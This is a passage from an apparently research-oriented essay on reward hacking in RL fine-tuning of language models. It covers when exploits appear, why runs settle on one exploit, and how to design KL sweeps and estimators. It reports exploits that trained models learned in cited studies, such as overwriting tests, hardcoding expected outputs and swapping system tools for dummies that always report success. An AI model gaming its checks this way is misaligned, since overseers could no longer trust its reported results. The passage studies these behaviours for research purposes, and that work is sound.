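The zeros for the lower learning rate probably mean that no run reached the threshold, since the study records the last training step as the onset for such runs. Excluding that recipe, the average error of five real runs is 27%. If onsets are roughly normally distributed, that error implies a standard deviation between single runs of about 40% of the typical onset. With a typical onset at step 100, about a third of runs would pass the threshold before step 60 or after step 140.

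The starting policy and the order of prompts also affected when exploits appeared. Some policies that started with a higher exploit rate took longer to reach the threshold than policies that rarely exploited at first. Training on easy prompts first led to earlier onset than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is because the hard prompts are then grouped late in training, when few correct answers compete with the exploit. That fits the earlier evidence that exploits spread faster when honest answers get little reward.

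More rollouts per prompt also made onset come at an earlier step, probably because the policy found the rare exploit sooner. But with the number of prompts per step fixed, a step with 64 rollouts per prompt used four times as many samples as a step with 16. If onset depended only on how many exploits the policy had sampled, runs with 64 rollouts would reach it in a quarter of the steps, after the same total number of samples. Onset at an earlier step therefore doesn't by itself mean that more rollouts make training riskier per sample.

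The collection includes runs at two KL coefficients, β = 0.001 and β = 0.01, but the paper does not compare them. The effect of the KL penalty on how much onset varies between runs is therefore still unknown, even in the largest dataset.

### How SimHack predicts an onset

SimHack doesn't model the network's weights. For every training prompt, it keeps the probabilities of three kinds of response: correct, exploiting and other. A simulated run goes as follows:

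1. Estimate the starting probabilities by sampling the untrained policy, with 1,024 responses per prompt in the test-writing environment.
2. Take the prompts that the recipe schedules for the next step and draw the set number of rollouts for each at random from its current probabilities.
3. Score each rollout as GRPO would, by subtracting the average reward for its prompt and dividing by the standard deviation.
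4. Use these scores to update the probabilities on every prompt, including prompts outside the batch.
5. Repeat until training would end, and record the step at which exploits reach half of the rollouts.

The update works on log-odds. Let Δ be the change since the start of training in the log-odds of exploiting, relative to "other", on one prompt. Apart from some smoothing over time, each step adds

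learning rate factor × (A · Δ + b)

The term b is the direct effect of the sampled batch, and A strengthens or weakens the change that has already built up. Both depend on which responses the batch contained and how well they scored. Correct responses have their own Δ, A and b. Each prompt has learned numbers for how strongly it influences other prompts and how strongly they influence it, so a rewarded exploit on one problem can make exploiting more likely on another. Li and colleagues' equation for the effect of one prompt on another contains a similar quantity, which they calculated from the network's gradients. SimHack instead fits its numbers to behaviour in real runs.

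Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model under one prompt order. They then ran it 100 times for each of the larger model's eight recipes. The ten fitting runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the larger model, not counting sampling the starting policy.

The simulator SimHack can forecast more accurately than five real runs of the same recipe, partly for a statistical reason. When ten runs are split in half, one half's median always lies below the median of all ten and the other half's lies above it. A forecast equal to the ten-run median would therefore have about half the error of a forecast from five runs, or roughly 12%. SimHack's error of 11.3% is about as low as a single forecast can get on this test.

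The simulator's advantage almost disappears for early onsets, which matter most to a cautious developer. The team also scored predictions of the step by which a fifth of runs have passed the threshold, penalizing late guesses more than early ones. The simulator's average penalty was 7.9%, compared with 8.3% for five real runs.

The simulator was more useful for choosing between recipes. Its ranking of the eight recipes had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the real ranking, compared with 0.67 for five real runs. The team then used it to select four new prompt orders. In real training, these delayed onset by 96.6% on average relative to four ordinary orders, and the models solved slightly more problems honestly before onset. If single runs vary by 40%, comparing one run of each kind of order would still rank the two kinds wrongly about one time in seven.

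SimHack can also rank prompts by how strongly exploits on them spread to other prompts. In the environment with visible examples, the top prompt was a grid-colouring problem for which the model had hardcoded three answers. But the simulator puts all exploits in one category, so it can't predict which of several exploits will dominate. Its forecasts also apply only to recipes that use the same environment and pool of prompts as the runs it was fitted to.

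### When timing varies most

Chance should affect timing most when an exploit is rare. Suppose the policy produces it once in 100,000 rollouts, and each step samples 256 rollouts. The first example appears after about 390 steps on average, but it appears within 20 steps in 5% of runs and after more than 1,170 in another 5%. When an exploit appears several times in every step, all runs start training on it at about the same time.

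Experiments with common exploits show little variation between runs. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the reward came from a flawed verifier instead of a learned reward model. Exploits rose from 56.2% of responses before reinforcement learning to 97.8% after it, and all five seeds showed the same rise. Wu and Tang's three-phase pattern of test tampering also appeared in all five seeds.

Six runs by Lyu and colleagues with two planted exploits gave similar results, using language models as judges instead of a learned reward model. The runs covered three pairs of exploits with two seeds each, and the leading exploit earned between three and five rewards per step at the start. Its onsets under the two seeds were steps 60 and 50 for one pair, 40 and 40 for another, and 60 and 50 for the last. The team evaluated only every ten steps, so ten steps was the smallest difference they could detect.

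Runs can still differ widely when an exploit is common from the start. In Li and colleagues' experiment, accepted wrong answers were common from the start, but the ten seeds ended with hack fractions from 0.02 to 0.56. Those answers earned the same reward as right ones, so the reward didn't push all the runs in the same direction.

### Different exploits under the same reward

Few studies repeat a run often enough to measure how often each exploit appears. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) trained simple controllers for simulated robots on six movement tasks, using 100 seeds per task. On some of the seeds where training was slower, a humanoid learned to hop on one leg, walk backwards or move in a swirling motion. These gaits weren't necessarily exploits, but they show that the same reward can lead to quite different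 behaviours.

*Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues, 2026) reports 20 runs that trained an agent, not a language model, to score against the computer-controlled goalie in a development version of an ice hockey game. The runs used the same reward but different seeds. Nine settled on one exploit, a snapshot from the left of the goal, and eleven on another, a backhand from the right. Training took between 16 and 152 minutes to converge.

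In other cases, only some runs exploit the reward at all. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) trained agents, again not language models, on a reward that levels off once a simulated need is met. In one setting where the agents could not tamper with the reward, two of the four runs (seeds 40 to 43) solved the task, while the other two kept collecting reward by repeating the same cycle.

For language models, the clearest case is one of the pairs of exploits that Lyu and colleagues planted. One exploit was a claim that advanced algorithms had confirmed the answer, and the other was a claim that certain theorems proved it. The algorithm claim appeared first under both seeds. It remained dominant under one seed, but under the other, the theorem claim appeared 20 steps later and had replaced it by step 300. The theorem claim's starting frequency doesn't explain the difference, because it was rarer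 at the start of the run where it took over, at 0.39% of responses compared with 0.59%.

This suggests that the first exploit can be more predictable than the final one. The evidence is weak, because it comes from two runs whose starting policies were also fine-tuned separately. No published RLHF study appears to have held a learned reward model fixed and counted how often each exploit came to dominate across many seeds. The dialogue experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues comes closest, but it varied the reward model as well as the policy run.

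### How many runs are enough

If an exploit wins in a fraction p of runs, the chance of seeing it win at least once in k independent runs is

1 − (1 − p)^k

For a 95% chance, k has to be at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p). An exploit that wins in one run out of five therefore needs 14 runs:

| Share of runs the exploit wins | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance of seeing it in three runs |
|---|---|---|
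| 50% | 5 | 88% |
| 20% | 14 | 49% |
| 10% | 29 | 27% |
| 5% | 59 | 14% |
| 1% | 299 | 3% |

Studies in this literature commonly use three seeds. If an exploit appears in one run in five, all three runs will lack it about half the time. When none of three runs shows an exploit, the 95% upper limit on the fraction of runs in which it appears is still 63%. After ten runs without it, the limit is 26%.

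Comparing two recipes takes many more runs. A researcher needs about 200 runs of each recipe to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result when the share of runs that an exploit wins falls from 20% to 10%. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) reports a similar difficulty for agents in a small grid world, where 11 seeds were enough to detect a 10-point difference in average success, but 93 were needed to detect a 10-point difference in the share of runs in which the agent learned the task.

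Estimating onset times takes fewer runs because each run gives a number rather than a yes or no. With a standard deviation of 40%, the average onset over ten runs has a standard error of about 13%. Detecting a doubling of the onset step takes about seven runs per recipe, while detecting a 25% difference takes around 40.

Testing each policy on more prompts does not replace training more runs. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to decide when to join a conversation, using a programmatic reward for correct decisions. They measured how much the decisions depended on the content of the model's reasoning. Three seeds gave effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each effect was statistically significant across the test examples, but one had the opposite sign from the other two.

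The runs also have to vary the right thing. Suppose a researcher trains J reward models and K policies against each. The variance of the overall average is

V_reward/J + V_policy/(J · K)

where V_reward is the variance between reward models and V_policy is the variance between policy runs that share one. If the two are equal, 20 policies trained against one reward model leave a variance of 1.05 V. Four policies against each of five reward models leave 0.25 V, with the same number of policy runs. A developer who has already chosen a reward model can ignore V_reward, but a claim about a training method or a preference dataset has to include it.

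Averages can also hide runs that found an exploit. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* reports results that are heavy-tailed or fall into two groups across seeds, so it drops the two best and two worst of nine runs and averages the rest. This average is a stable estimate of typical performance, but it would not show whether two runs had collapsed into an exploit, so it should be reported with a count of exploiting runs.

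Blocking known exploits can take much less compute than adding seeds when the goal is to find rare ones. After their 20 ordinary runs had produced only two kinds of shot, Fuchs and colleagues trained agents one after another, giving each no reward for shots that resembled those of earlier agents. Ten rounds produced both original kinds and eight more. Lyu and colleagues did something similar with language models, blocking the exploit that had won before in two runs. A different exploit appeared in each, only 10 steps later than the original had in one run and 20 in the other. But blocking changes the reward, so these runs can show that an exploit exists, but not how often it would win or when it would appear in the original sweep.

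## Why does a run settle on one exploit?

A run may settle on an exploit because that exploit earns more reward than any other. It may also settle on an exploit it happened to find early, and then stop sampling the rest. In that case the run is path-dependent, meaning its final behaviour depends on its history as well as on its reward and β.

### Chance discovery

Training can reinforce an exploit only after the policy has produced it. If 1% of responses contain the exploit, the probability that it appears at least once is 15% in a group of 16 rollouts (1 − 0.99¹⁶) and 47% in a group of 64. Each training step covers many prompts, so an exploit that works on all of them usually appears early in training. With 32 groups of 16 rollouts per step, the probability that it appears in a given step is 99%. Chance matters more for an exploit that works on only a few prompts.

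Chance can also separate two exploits that start out equally common. If each has a 1% chance of appearing in a sample, about 28% of groups of 16 samples contain at least one of them, and 92% of those groups contain only one of the two. GRPO then reinforces the exploit that was sampled, which gives that exploit a lead.

### How an early lead grows

Under the simple gradient ascent described earlier, the logit of a response changes at the rate π · (r − r̄), where r̄ is the policy's average reward. If two responses to a prompt both earn a reward of 1 and all others earn 0 or 1, r̄ is the pass rate V. Subtracting one rate from the other gives, up to a constant factor, the equation that Li and colleagues use:

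d ln(π₁/π₂)/dt = (π₁ − π₂) · (1 − V)

The more common response pulls ahead even though both earn the same reward, because the policy samples it more often. In this invented example, one exploit starts at 2%, another at 1%, and ordinary answers earn nothing. Time is measured in units of how long the exploits take to reach half of all answers together:

| Time | Leader | Rival | Ordinary answers | Leader ÷ rival | Entropy (nats) |
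|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1% | 97% | 2 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 7% | 3% | 90% | 3 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 43% | 7% | 50% | 6 | 0.90 |
| 1.3 | 85% | 5% | 10% | 16 | 0.53 |
| 3.3 | 97% | 2% | 1% | 50 | 0.15 |

The rival becomes more common at first because it takes probability from ordinary answers. It then loses probability to the leader, but at the end it is still about twice as common as when training began. An early lead therefore makes one exploit dominant fairly quickly, but eliminating the rival takes much longer.

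In practice, learning may stop before the rival exploit disappears. At a pass rate of 99%, about 85% of groups of 16 contain only rewarded answers. GRPO compares answers within a group, so those groups provide no learning signal, and the mix of exploits stays roughly the same.

The equation assumes that each prompt has its own parameters. A real network shares parameters across prompts, which adds the cross-prompt effects described earlier and can reverse a lead.

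Lyu and colleagues measured the early growth in runs that used language models as judges instead of a learned reward model. In the main runs, the winning exploit collected between 234 and 804 rewards before its onset, 1.2 to 2.6 times as fast as expected from its starting frequency. Reinforcement was therefore under way well before the exploit passed the onset threshold.

### When the rival earns more

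Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, give a version of the equation that also covers unequal rewards:

d ln(π₁/π₂)/dt = π₁ · A₁ − π₂ · A₂

Here A is the advantage of a response, its reward minus the policy's average reward. A response that is half as common as the most common one needs more than twice the advantage to gain on it.

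The leading exploit is sure to keep its lead only if no other exploit has a higher reward, although Sinha and colleagues describe its rise as irreversible. As the leading exploit takes over, the average reward approaches that exploit's own reward, so its advantage shrinks towards zero. An exploit with a higher reward keeps a positive advantage and eventually overtakes it.

That can take a long time. Suppose the leader earns 1 and makes up nearly all answers, while the rival earns 1.1. In the table's units, the rival needs about 12 units of time to grow from 2% to half of all answers, and about 2,000 if it starts from 0.01%. With a finite number of rollouts, an answer that rare may not appear before training ends.

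Lyu and colleagues saw both outcomes in the four runs described earlier. In three, a higher-reward exploit took over, with its onset 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first exploit's. They explain the delay in the same way, saying that once the first exploit fills most of a group, only an exploit that the judge accepts more often can beat the group's average. In the fourth run, the rival dropped out even though the judge accepted it on 90% of problems and the dominant exploit on only 61%. This is the clearest case of a language model staying with the lower-reward of two exploits, although it is only one run.

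### Entropy collapse

Entropy measures the variety in a policy's samples. For a single choice it is −Σ π · ln π, summed over the options, and for language models researchers usually average it over tokens. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tracks entropy in 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. To avoid reward hacking, the team used programmatic checks of mathematics and code as rewards, so the results concern loss of variety in general, not exploits.

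On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. In runs without an entropy bonus or KL penalty, one curve fitted the relation between accuracy R and entropy H:

R = −a · exp(H) + b

Accuracy reaches its ceiling of b − a when entropy reaches zero. For the Qwen 2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted final accuracy with a typical error of 0.5 percentage points in mathematics and 1.9 in code. Three reinforcement learning algorithms gave the same curve, which suggests that a and b depend on the model and the data.

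Cui and colleagues also derived what makes entropy fall. For a policy with a separate logit for each response, one small step of gradient ascent changes entropy by about

−(learning rate) · Cov(ln π, π · A)

with the covariance taken over the policy's own responses. Reinforcing an answer that is already common lowers entropy, while reinforcing a rare one raises it. In a run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the measured covariance and the fall in entropy followed very similar curves. The covariance stayed positive throughout, so entropy kept falling.

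This formula implies that monitoring entropy can miss an exploit. In the table above, entropy is 0.15 nats when the policy almost always gives an ordinary answer, rises to 0.90 as the exploits spread, and returns to 0.15 once the leading exploit dominates. Real ordinary answers vary much more than the single category in the example, so the rise might not be visible in practice. Token entropy can also stay high while a policy uses one exploit in many different wordings.

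Low entropy doesn't reliably mean poor performance either. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several training methods with programmatic rewards, and their final accuracy did not follow the order of their entropies. One method drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet its 7-billion-parameter model still solved 71% of a standard set of mathematics problems. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the relation between entropy and performance depended on both the task and the scoring method. Cui and colleagues say their curve may not be universal.

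### When the objective itself favours one exploit

A policy can lose variety even if training reaches the exact solution of the penalized objective. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that under common settings the optimal policy puts most of its probability on a single kind of response.

One reason is that the exponential factor in the exact solution magnifies small reward differences. At β = 0.01, a difference of only 0.1 changes the odds 22,000-fold. The other reason is that equally rewarded exploits keep their original odds however low β is, so if one is much more likely than the other under the reference policy, it is also much more likely under the optimal policy.

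This kind of concentration doesn't depend on the run's history, so every run that reached the exact solution would use the same exploits in the same proportions. Under the early-leader equation, however, small chance differences can grow into different outcomes.

The two accounts also differ on equally rewarded exploits. In the table, gradient ascent without a penalty turned odds of 2 to 1 into 50 to 1, while the exact solution would have kept them at 2 to 1. Sinha and colleagues say their equation holds regardless of KL regularization, as long as the objective remains expected reward, but a KL penalty changes the objective by effectively subtracting β · ln(π/π₀) from each response's reward. An exploit that has grown faster than its rival therefore gets less reward after the penalty, and the gap stops growing.

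The KL penalty's pull back toward the reference policy is weak at small β. A rival exploit whose probability has fallen from 1% to 0.01% gets a bonus of β · ln 100, or 0.23 at β = 0.05. If training subtracts the penalty from the reward, it applies only to sampled responses, so it can't directly raise the rival's probability until the policy samples that exploit again. Reference resets would weaken the pull further, since each reset builds the current leading exploit into the new reference policy.

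### Settings that change exploration

A larger β, an entropy bonus, looser clipping and more rollouts can all keep a run sampling rare responses, but through different mechanisms.

A larger β keeps competing exploits closer to their original frequencies and limits how far any exploit can spread. In Cui and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty kept entropy stable but lowered accuracy.

An entropy bonus rewards variety directly. Cui and colleagues found that coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, while 0.01 made entropy explode. At 0.005, entropy was stable, but accuracy was no better than without the bonus. The bonus encourages every rare token, including useless ones, so it may vary the wording without adding different strategies.

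Sinha and colleagues tested GRPO with an entropy bonus on a grid with four equally rewarded regions, and the agent still put most of its probability on one. When they divided each reward by how often the outcome appeared in its group of samples, the agent visited all four. The agent was not a language model, but the test shows that an entropy bonus doesn't necessarily stop a policy from concentrating on whichever outcome gets ahead early.

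**Looser clipping** lets rare tokens become common faster. PPO and many versions of GRPO stop reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by 20% since the policy generated the current batch. At that limit, a token would need about 34 batches to go from 0.1% to 50%, compared with about 25 at a limit of 28%. The limit matters little for common tokens, because a token at 90% can't rise by 20%. In Cui and colleagues' tests, the looser limit raised entropy and early accuracy, but training gradually became unstable.

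Limiting updates on the few tokens with the highest covariance between log-probability and advantage worked better. One method that does this, KL-Cov, raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average score from 45.8 to 52.2. A related method, Clip-Cov, reached 50.3, but in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, a 7-billion-parameter Clip-Cov run fell from 60.8% accuracy to 0.2% within 400 steps and never recovered. By then nearly all its answers were wrong, so there were few differences in reward to learn from.

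**More rollouts** make discovery more likely, with the chance of sampling a 1% exploit at least once rising from 15% with 16 rollouts per prompt to 47% with 64. The effect on learning is smaller, because GRPO averages its update over the group. If only that exploit earns any reward, the same increase in rollouts makes the average push towards it about 1.8 times as strong, for four times the samples.

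These settings affect exploits and rare good answers alike, so looser clipping and more rollouts should bring the first exploit sooner, and an entropy bonus may too. Deng and colleagues' runs with more rollouts reached onset at an earlier step. More exploration should also keep higher-reward alternatives available for longer, making a run less likely to get stuck on a low-reward early exploit. None of the studies here measures both effects in the same runs.

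### Evidence from earlier training

Khalifa and colleagues tested whether training before reinforcement learning matters, again with a programmatic reward. They removed the few cheating solutions from their 7-billion-parameter model's fine-tuning data and repeated the same reinforcement learning. The model's cheating rate stayed near zero instead of reaching 96%, and it solved about 78% of the puzzles without cheating.

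Both models relied on one main exploit. The model fine-tuned on cheating solutions overrode the test, while the smaller model, which was not fine-tuned, changed the puzzle's target number. The smaller model's cheats varied slightly more, since about 7% of them also changed the input numbers.

Khalifa and colleagues also see signs of collapse in how the models respond to sampling temperature. The fine-tuned model cheated 96% of the time when it always chose the most likely token and 85% of the time with ordinary sampling, while the smaller model stayed at about 60% either way. I think this is, if anything, evidence against collapse, because a policy that had fully collapsed onto one exploit would use it under both kinds of sampling.

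The experiment shows that the starting policy matters, as the exact solution predicts, but not that events during reinforcement learning matter. The same is true of *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which trained two checkpoints of one 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on the same rollouts with the same random rewards. Training affected the checkpoints differently, even though they were only 5 billion tokens apart after about 3.9 trillion tokens of pretraining.

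Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, did use learned reward models. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model with DPO at three values of β, then continued with reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems, using three small reward models for the proxy reward. They measured damage as the total amount by which proxy reward exceeded true accuracy during training, after rescaling both by their starting values:

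| β in DPO | Damage | Entropy after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 31.1 | about 0.81–0.82 |
| 1.00 | 43.0 | about 0.81–0.82 |
| 2.38 | 145.8 | about 0.81–0.82 |

Sahoo and colleagues conclude that cautious offline training makes later exploitation worse, because a larger β leaves the policy with less variety. The damage figures fit the conclusion, but the explanation is poorly supported. Entropy was nearly the same in all three policies, and the most cautious one gained entropy during reinforcement learning. Their proposition that a larger β lowers entropy also contradicts the derivation in their appendix, where entropy rises with β.

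The damage figures are weak evidence too. The penalty in the reinforcement learning stage also grew with β, so the runs differed in more than their history. The paper reports no repeated seeds, and three values would fall in increasing order by chance one time in six. Rescaled accuracy also exceeded proxy reward for most of training, and the damage measure ignores those periods.

### Does the best-paid exploit win anyway?

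The rival view is that a run's history matters little, and that runs converge because one exploit earns the most reward. Fuchs and colleagues interpret their ice hockey agents roughly this way. Their algorithm included an entropy bonus, yet every ordinary run still ended with one of the same two shots.

The reward probably explains why the runs settled on so few kinds of shot. It doesn't explain why they split nine to eleven, since all of them had the same reward. Training stopped once an agent reached a 90% chance of scoring or went 50,000 steps without improving, so if one shot was slightly better, most runs may have ended before it could replace the other.

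Agreement between seeds is weaker evidence for this view than it seems. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, exploits became nearly universal in all five seeds, but they already made up more than half of accepted answers at the start. From that starting point, the seeds would agree whether runs settle on the exploit that is most common early or the one that earns the most reward. The study also measured all exploits together as a single share, so the runs could have differed in which wrong answers they used.

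In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two large models on varied coding environments with programmatic rewards and no KL penalty. Both models learned many exploits rather than settling on one, because most exploits worked on only some tasks. GPT-OSS 120B most often overwrote the tests or read the expected outputs and returned them, while Kimi K2.5 most often hardcoded the expected outputs.

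Both models also replaced programs such as bash and Python with dummies that always report success, an exploit that worked throughout one environment. It had not become dominant by the end of training, though Yudelson and Ivanov think it might have in a longer run. That outcome would favour the rival view, but a shorter run would still show whichever exploits were easiest to find.

The evidence is consistent with runs favouring the exploit that earns the most reward among those the policy still samples, which depend on the run's history. When exploits earn the same reward, history has more influence, as in Li and colleagues' experiment, where ten seeds ended with very different amounts of cheating. Most of these studies use pass-or-fail rewards, which make ties common. A learned reward model gives continuous scores, so exact ties should be rare. I therefore expect runs to settle on the highest-scoring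 exploit more often in ordinary RLHF, provided that the policy finds it early enough and training lasts long enough.

### Branching a run

The direct test of path dependence is to branch one run at several checkpoints. A researcher saves the policy and optimizer state at, for example, steps 50, 100 and 200, then starts several continuations from each checkpoint with new seeds but the same reward, β and remaining schedule. The researcher records which exploit each continuation ends with and compares the results with those of fresh runs from the reference policy.

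If continuations of a run from step 50 end with the same mix of exploits as fresh runs, the first 50 steps did not affect which exploit the run settles on. If all continuations from step 200 end with the exploit that was leading at step 200, while fresh runs often end with another, the run settled on that exploit between steps 50 and 200.

The test works best when fresh runs don't nearly all end with the same exploit. If half of fresh runs end with one exploit and half with another, eight continuations would all end with the same one only 0.8% of the time without lock-in. If 90% of fresh runs end with one exploit, all eight continuations would end with it 43% of the time even without lock-in.

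No published study appears to have done this with a language model. The closest is *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (Alam and Rastogi, 2025), which changed the reward during training instead of changing the seed. Alam and Rastogi trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to choose the largest set of activities that don't overlap, with programmatic rewards and no KL penalty. For the first 10, 20 or 30 of 120 updates, they rewarded the model only for sorting the activities by finishing time, a useful first step towards the solution, and after that only for the correct number of activities.

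Training on the sorting reward alone taught the model to give the sorted list as its final answer. After 10 updates, the model could still recover once the reward changed. After 20 it recovered poorly, and after 30 its accuracy did not improve even on the training problems. All three runs started from the same model and finished on the same reward, and even the run with 30 sorting updates had 90 updates left to recover. That run probably failed because the model had almost stopped producing correct answers, so the new reward had little to reinforce.

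## How should a sweep be run and read so that its chart can be trusted?

Suppose a team wants to chart what happens when policies optimize one reward model up to a KL of 64 nats. It trains PPO policies at β = 0.10, 0.05 and 0.025, with five seeds at each value. The team halves β at each step because KL is so sensitive to it. In Stiennon and colleagues' experiment, halving β multiplied the KL by five.

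The team saves a checkpoint when a run's KL passes 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, 36, 49 and 64 nats. These points are evenly spaced in d, the square root of KL, and this spacing puts more of them where gold reward changes fastest. Eight checkpoints spaced evenly in KL would include only one below 16 nats. Without a KL penalty, saving at equal intervals of training steps gives roughly this spacing, since KL then grows with the square of the number of steps.

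At every checkpoint, the policy answers the same 500 test prompts four times each. For each response, the team records the proxy reward, the gold reward, the log-ratio, the length, and which listed exploits it contains. The list comes from a pilot run that went well past the peak, and the team fixes the definitions and thresholds before the main runs. With 2,000 responses, an exploit frequency of 25% has a standard error of 1 to 2 percentage points, depending on how alike the four answers to a prompt are. Keeping every response lets the team go back and count an exploit it notices later.

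### Reading the results

This invented table shows two of the five seeds at each β. Onset is the first checkpoint where at least 25% of responses contain the exploit, and all values are in nats.

| β | Seed | Last checkpoint | Highest gold reward | Padding | Stock closings | Invented sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 | 4 | 4 | none | none | none |
| 0.10 | 2 | 4 | 4 | none | none | none |
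| 0.05 | 1 | 25 | 16 | 9 | 16 | none |
| 0.05 | 2 | 16 | 16 | 9 | none | none |
| 0.025 | 1 | 64 | 16 | 9 | 25 | 36 |
| 0.025 | 2 | 64 | 25 | 16 | 9 | none |

Only three of the six runs show a peak. In the other three, gold reward was highest at the last checkpoint, so the peak could lie anywhere beyond it. The three observed peaks are at 16, 16 and 25 nats. Gold reward is so flat near its maximum that the difference between 16 and 25 may be noise.

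An onset of 9 means the exploit passed 25% between 4 and 9 nats. "None" means only that it hadn't passed 25% by the last checkpoint. Invented sources appeared in one of six runs, but only two runs reached 36 nats, so the better estimate is one in two.

The same correction applies to averages. Stock closings have a mean onset of 16.7 nats if the team drops the runs without an onset, and 12.3 if it uses their last checkpoint. The Kaplan–Meier estimate, a standard method for incomplete observations, divides the number of onsets at each checkpoint by the number of runs that got there without one. At 9 nats, one of four such runs has its onset, leaving 75% without one. At 16 nats, one of the remaining three does, leaving 50%, so the median onset is 16 nats. This method assumes that the runs that stopped early would have gone on to behave like the others, which is doubtful here because they stopped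 early under a stronger penalty. The team should pool different values of β only if their exploit frequencies agree at the KLs they share.

Padding appeared before stock closings in three of the four runs that show which came first. One of those three is the second run at β = 0.05, which ended before stock closings appeared. The runs at β = 0.10 don't show the order.

### Estimating KL from samples

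The usual estimates of KL come from Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*. For a response y sampled from the policy, let r = π₀(y)/π(y). Then

k1 = −ln r

k2 = ½ · (ln r)²

k3 = r − 1 − ln r

k1 is the plain log-ratio. It is right on average, but it is negative for any response that the reference policy finds more likely. k2 is never negative, but its average is close to the KL only when the two policies are similar. k3 adds r − 1 to k1, which makes it non-negative without changing its average, because r averages 1 over the policy's responses.

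Schulman compared the three on pairs of normal distributions. The first two rows below restate those results in nats, and the last row applies the same formulas to a KL typical of RLHF:

| True KL | Spread (s.d.) of k1 | Average of k2 | Spread of k2 | Spread of k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 60 | 47 | about 22,000 |

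Schulman concluded that k3 appears strictly better than k2. k3 also beats k1 in the first two rows, but in this example that advantage ends at about 0.63 nats. Beyond that, the average of r depends on very rare responses that are far more likely under the reference policy than under the policy. The KL estimate is too low if the sample misses them and enormous if it contains one.

The same problem occurs with language models. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) measured how far a GPT-2 model had moved after DPO training to write positive film reviews. With 512 prompts and one response per prompt, k1 gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3, applied to whole responses, gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. The paper attributes k3's lower average to numerical instability and its larger spread to negative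 reviews, which the trained model rarely writes but which were likely under the original model.

Training libraries usually apply k3 to each token and add up the results. This is much safer because the KL at a single token is usually small.

Amini and colleagues recommend another method, which calculates the exact KL over the whole vocabulary at each position of a sampled response. It reduced the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11, about as much as doubling the sample would. The method can have a larger variance than k1, contrary to their claim, as *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) shows with a counterexample using two-token responses. The following case matches its figures. The policy chooses evenly between two first tokens, A and B, while the reference policy gives them probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4. After A the two policies agree,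 and after B the policy always writes a token to which the reference gives 1/3. Every response then has a log-ratio of ln 2 (about 0.69), so k1 is right every time, while the per-token method gives 0.14 after A and 1.24 after B. The same paper still found that the method helped in practice, reducing the standard deviation for a single response from 3.32 to 2.05.

If storing probabilities for the whole vocabulary takes too much memory, the team can calculate the most likely tokens' contribution to the KL exactly and estimate the rest from a sampled token, as *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) does.

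All these estimates require responses sampled from the policy being measured. According to PyTorch's documentation for its k3 function, the result no longer estimates the KL in either direction if the tokens come from any other source. Responses sampled at a lower temperature, with unlikely tokens excluded, or from an earlier checkpoint would therefore put a point in the wrong place on the chart.

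### Checking that β works

An estimate that measures KL well can still make a bad penalty. As described earlier, differentiating k1 gives no penalty on average, and differentiating k3 penalizes the reversed KL. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) and *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) both show that k2 is a biased estimate of KL but has the right gradient when the responses come from the current policy. Kimi k1.5 used k2 and DeepSeekMath used k3, according to *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026).

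Long responses add another complication because, as Tang and Munos point out, adding up correct gradients for each token still leaves out how an early token affects the KL of later ones.

*A Comedy of Estimators* tested the consequences on math problems, with β between 0.05 and 1 and a programmatic reward instead of a learned reward model. With k1 in the loss, some runs became unstable, and the stable ones did about as well as runs without a penalty. Subtracting k3 from the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β. Subtracting k1 from the reward, which gives the correct gradient, was stable and produced the best models.

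A sweep over β with k1 in the loss would compare runs that differ only in noise. The team can test for this with little compute by taking a policy that has already moved away from the reference, setting the reward to zero, and training on the penalty alone. KL should fall. In a small simulation by Tang and Munos, it fell with the correct gradient and rose with k1 in the loss.

### Longer answers and uneven prompts

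*Sparse but Critical* (2026) proves that a response's KL adds up over its tokens. A policy that learns to pad its responses therefore moves to the right on the chart even if its shift per token stays the same. It would not move on a chart of KL per token.

KL per response is the better horizontal axis, because the exact solution and the best-of-n formula both use it. The chart should also show average response length, and anyone comparing two studies should check which KL they report. "KL per token" is ambiguous because it can be averaged over responses or over tokens. If one response has 100 tokens at 0.2 nats each and another has 900 tokens at 0.02 nats each, the average over responses is 0.11 and the average over tokens is 0.038.

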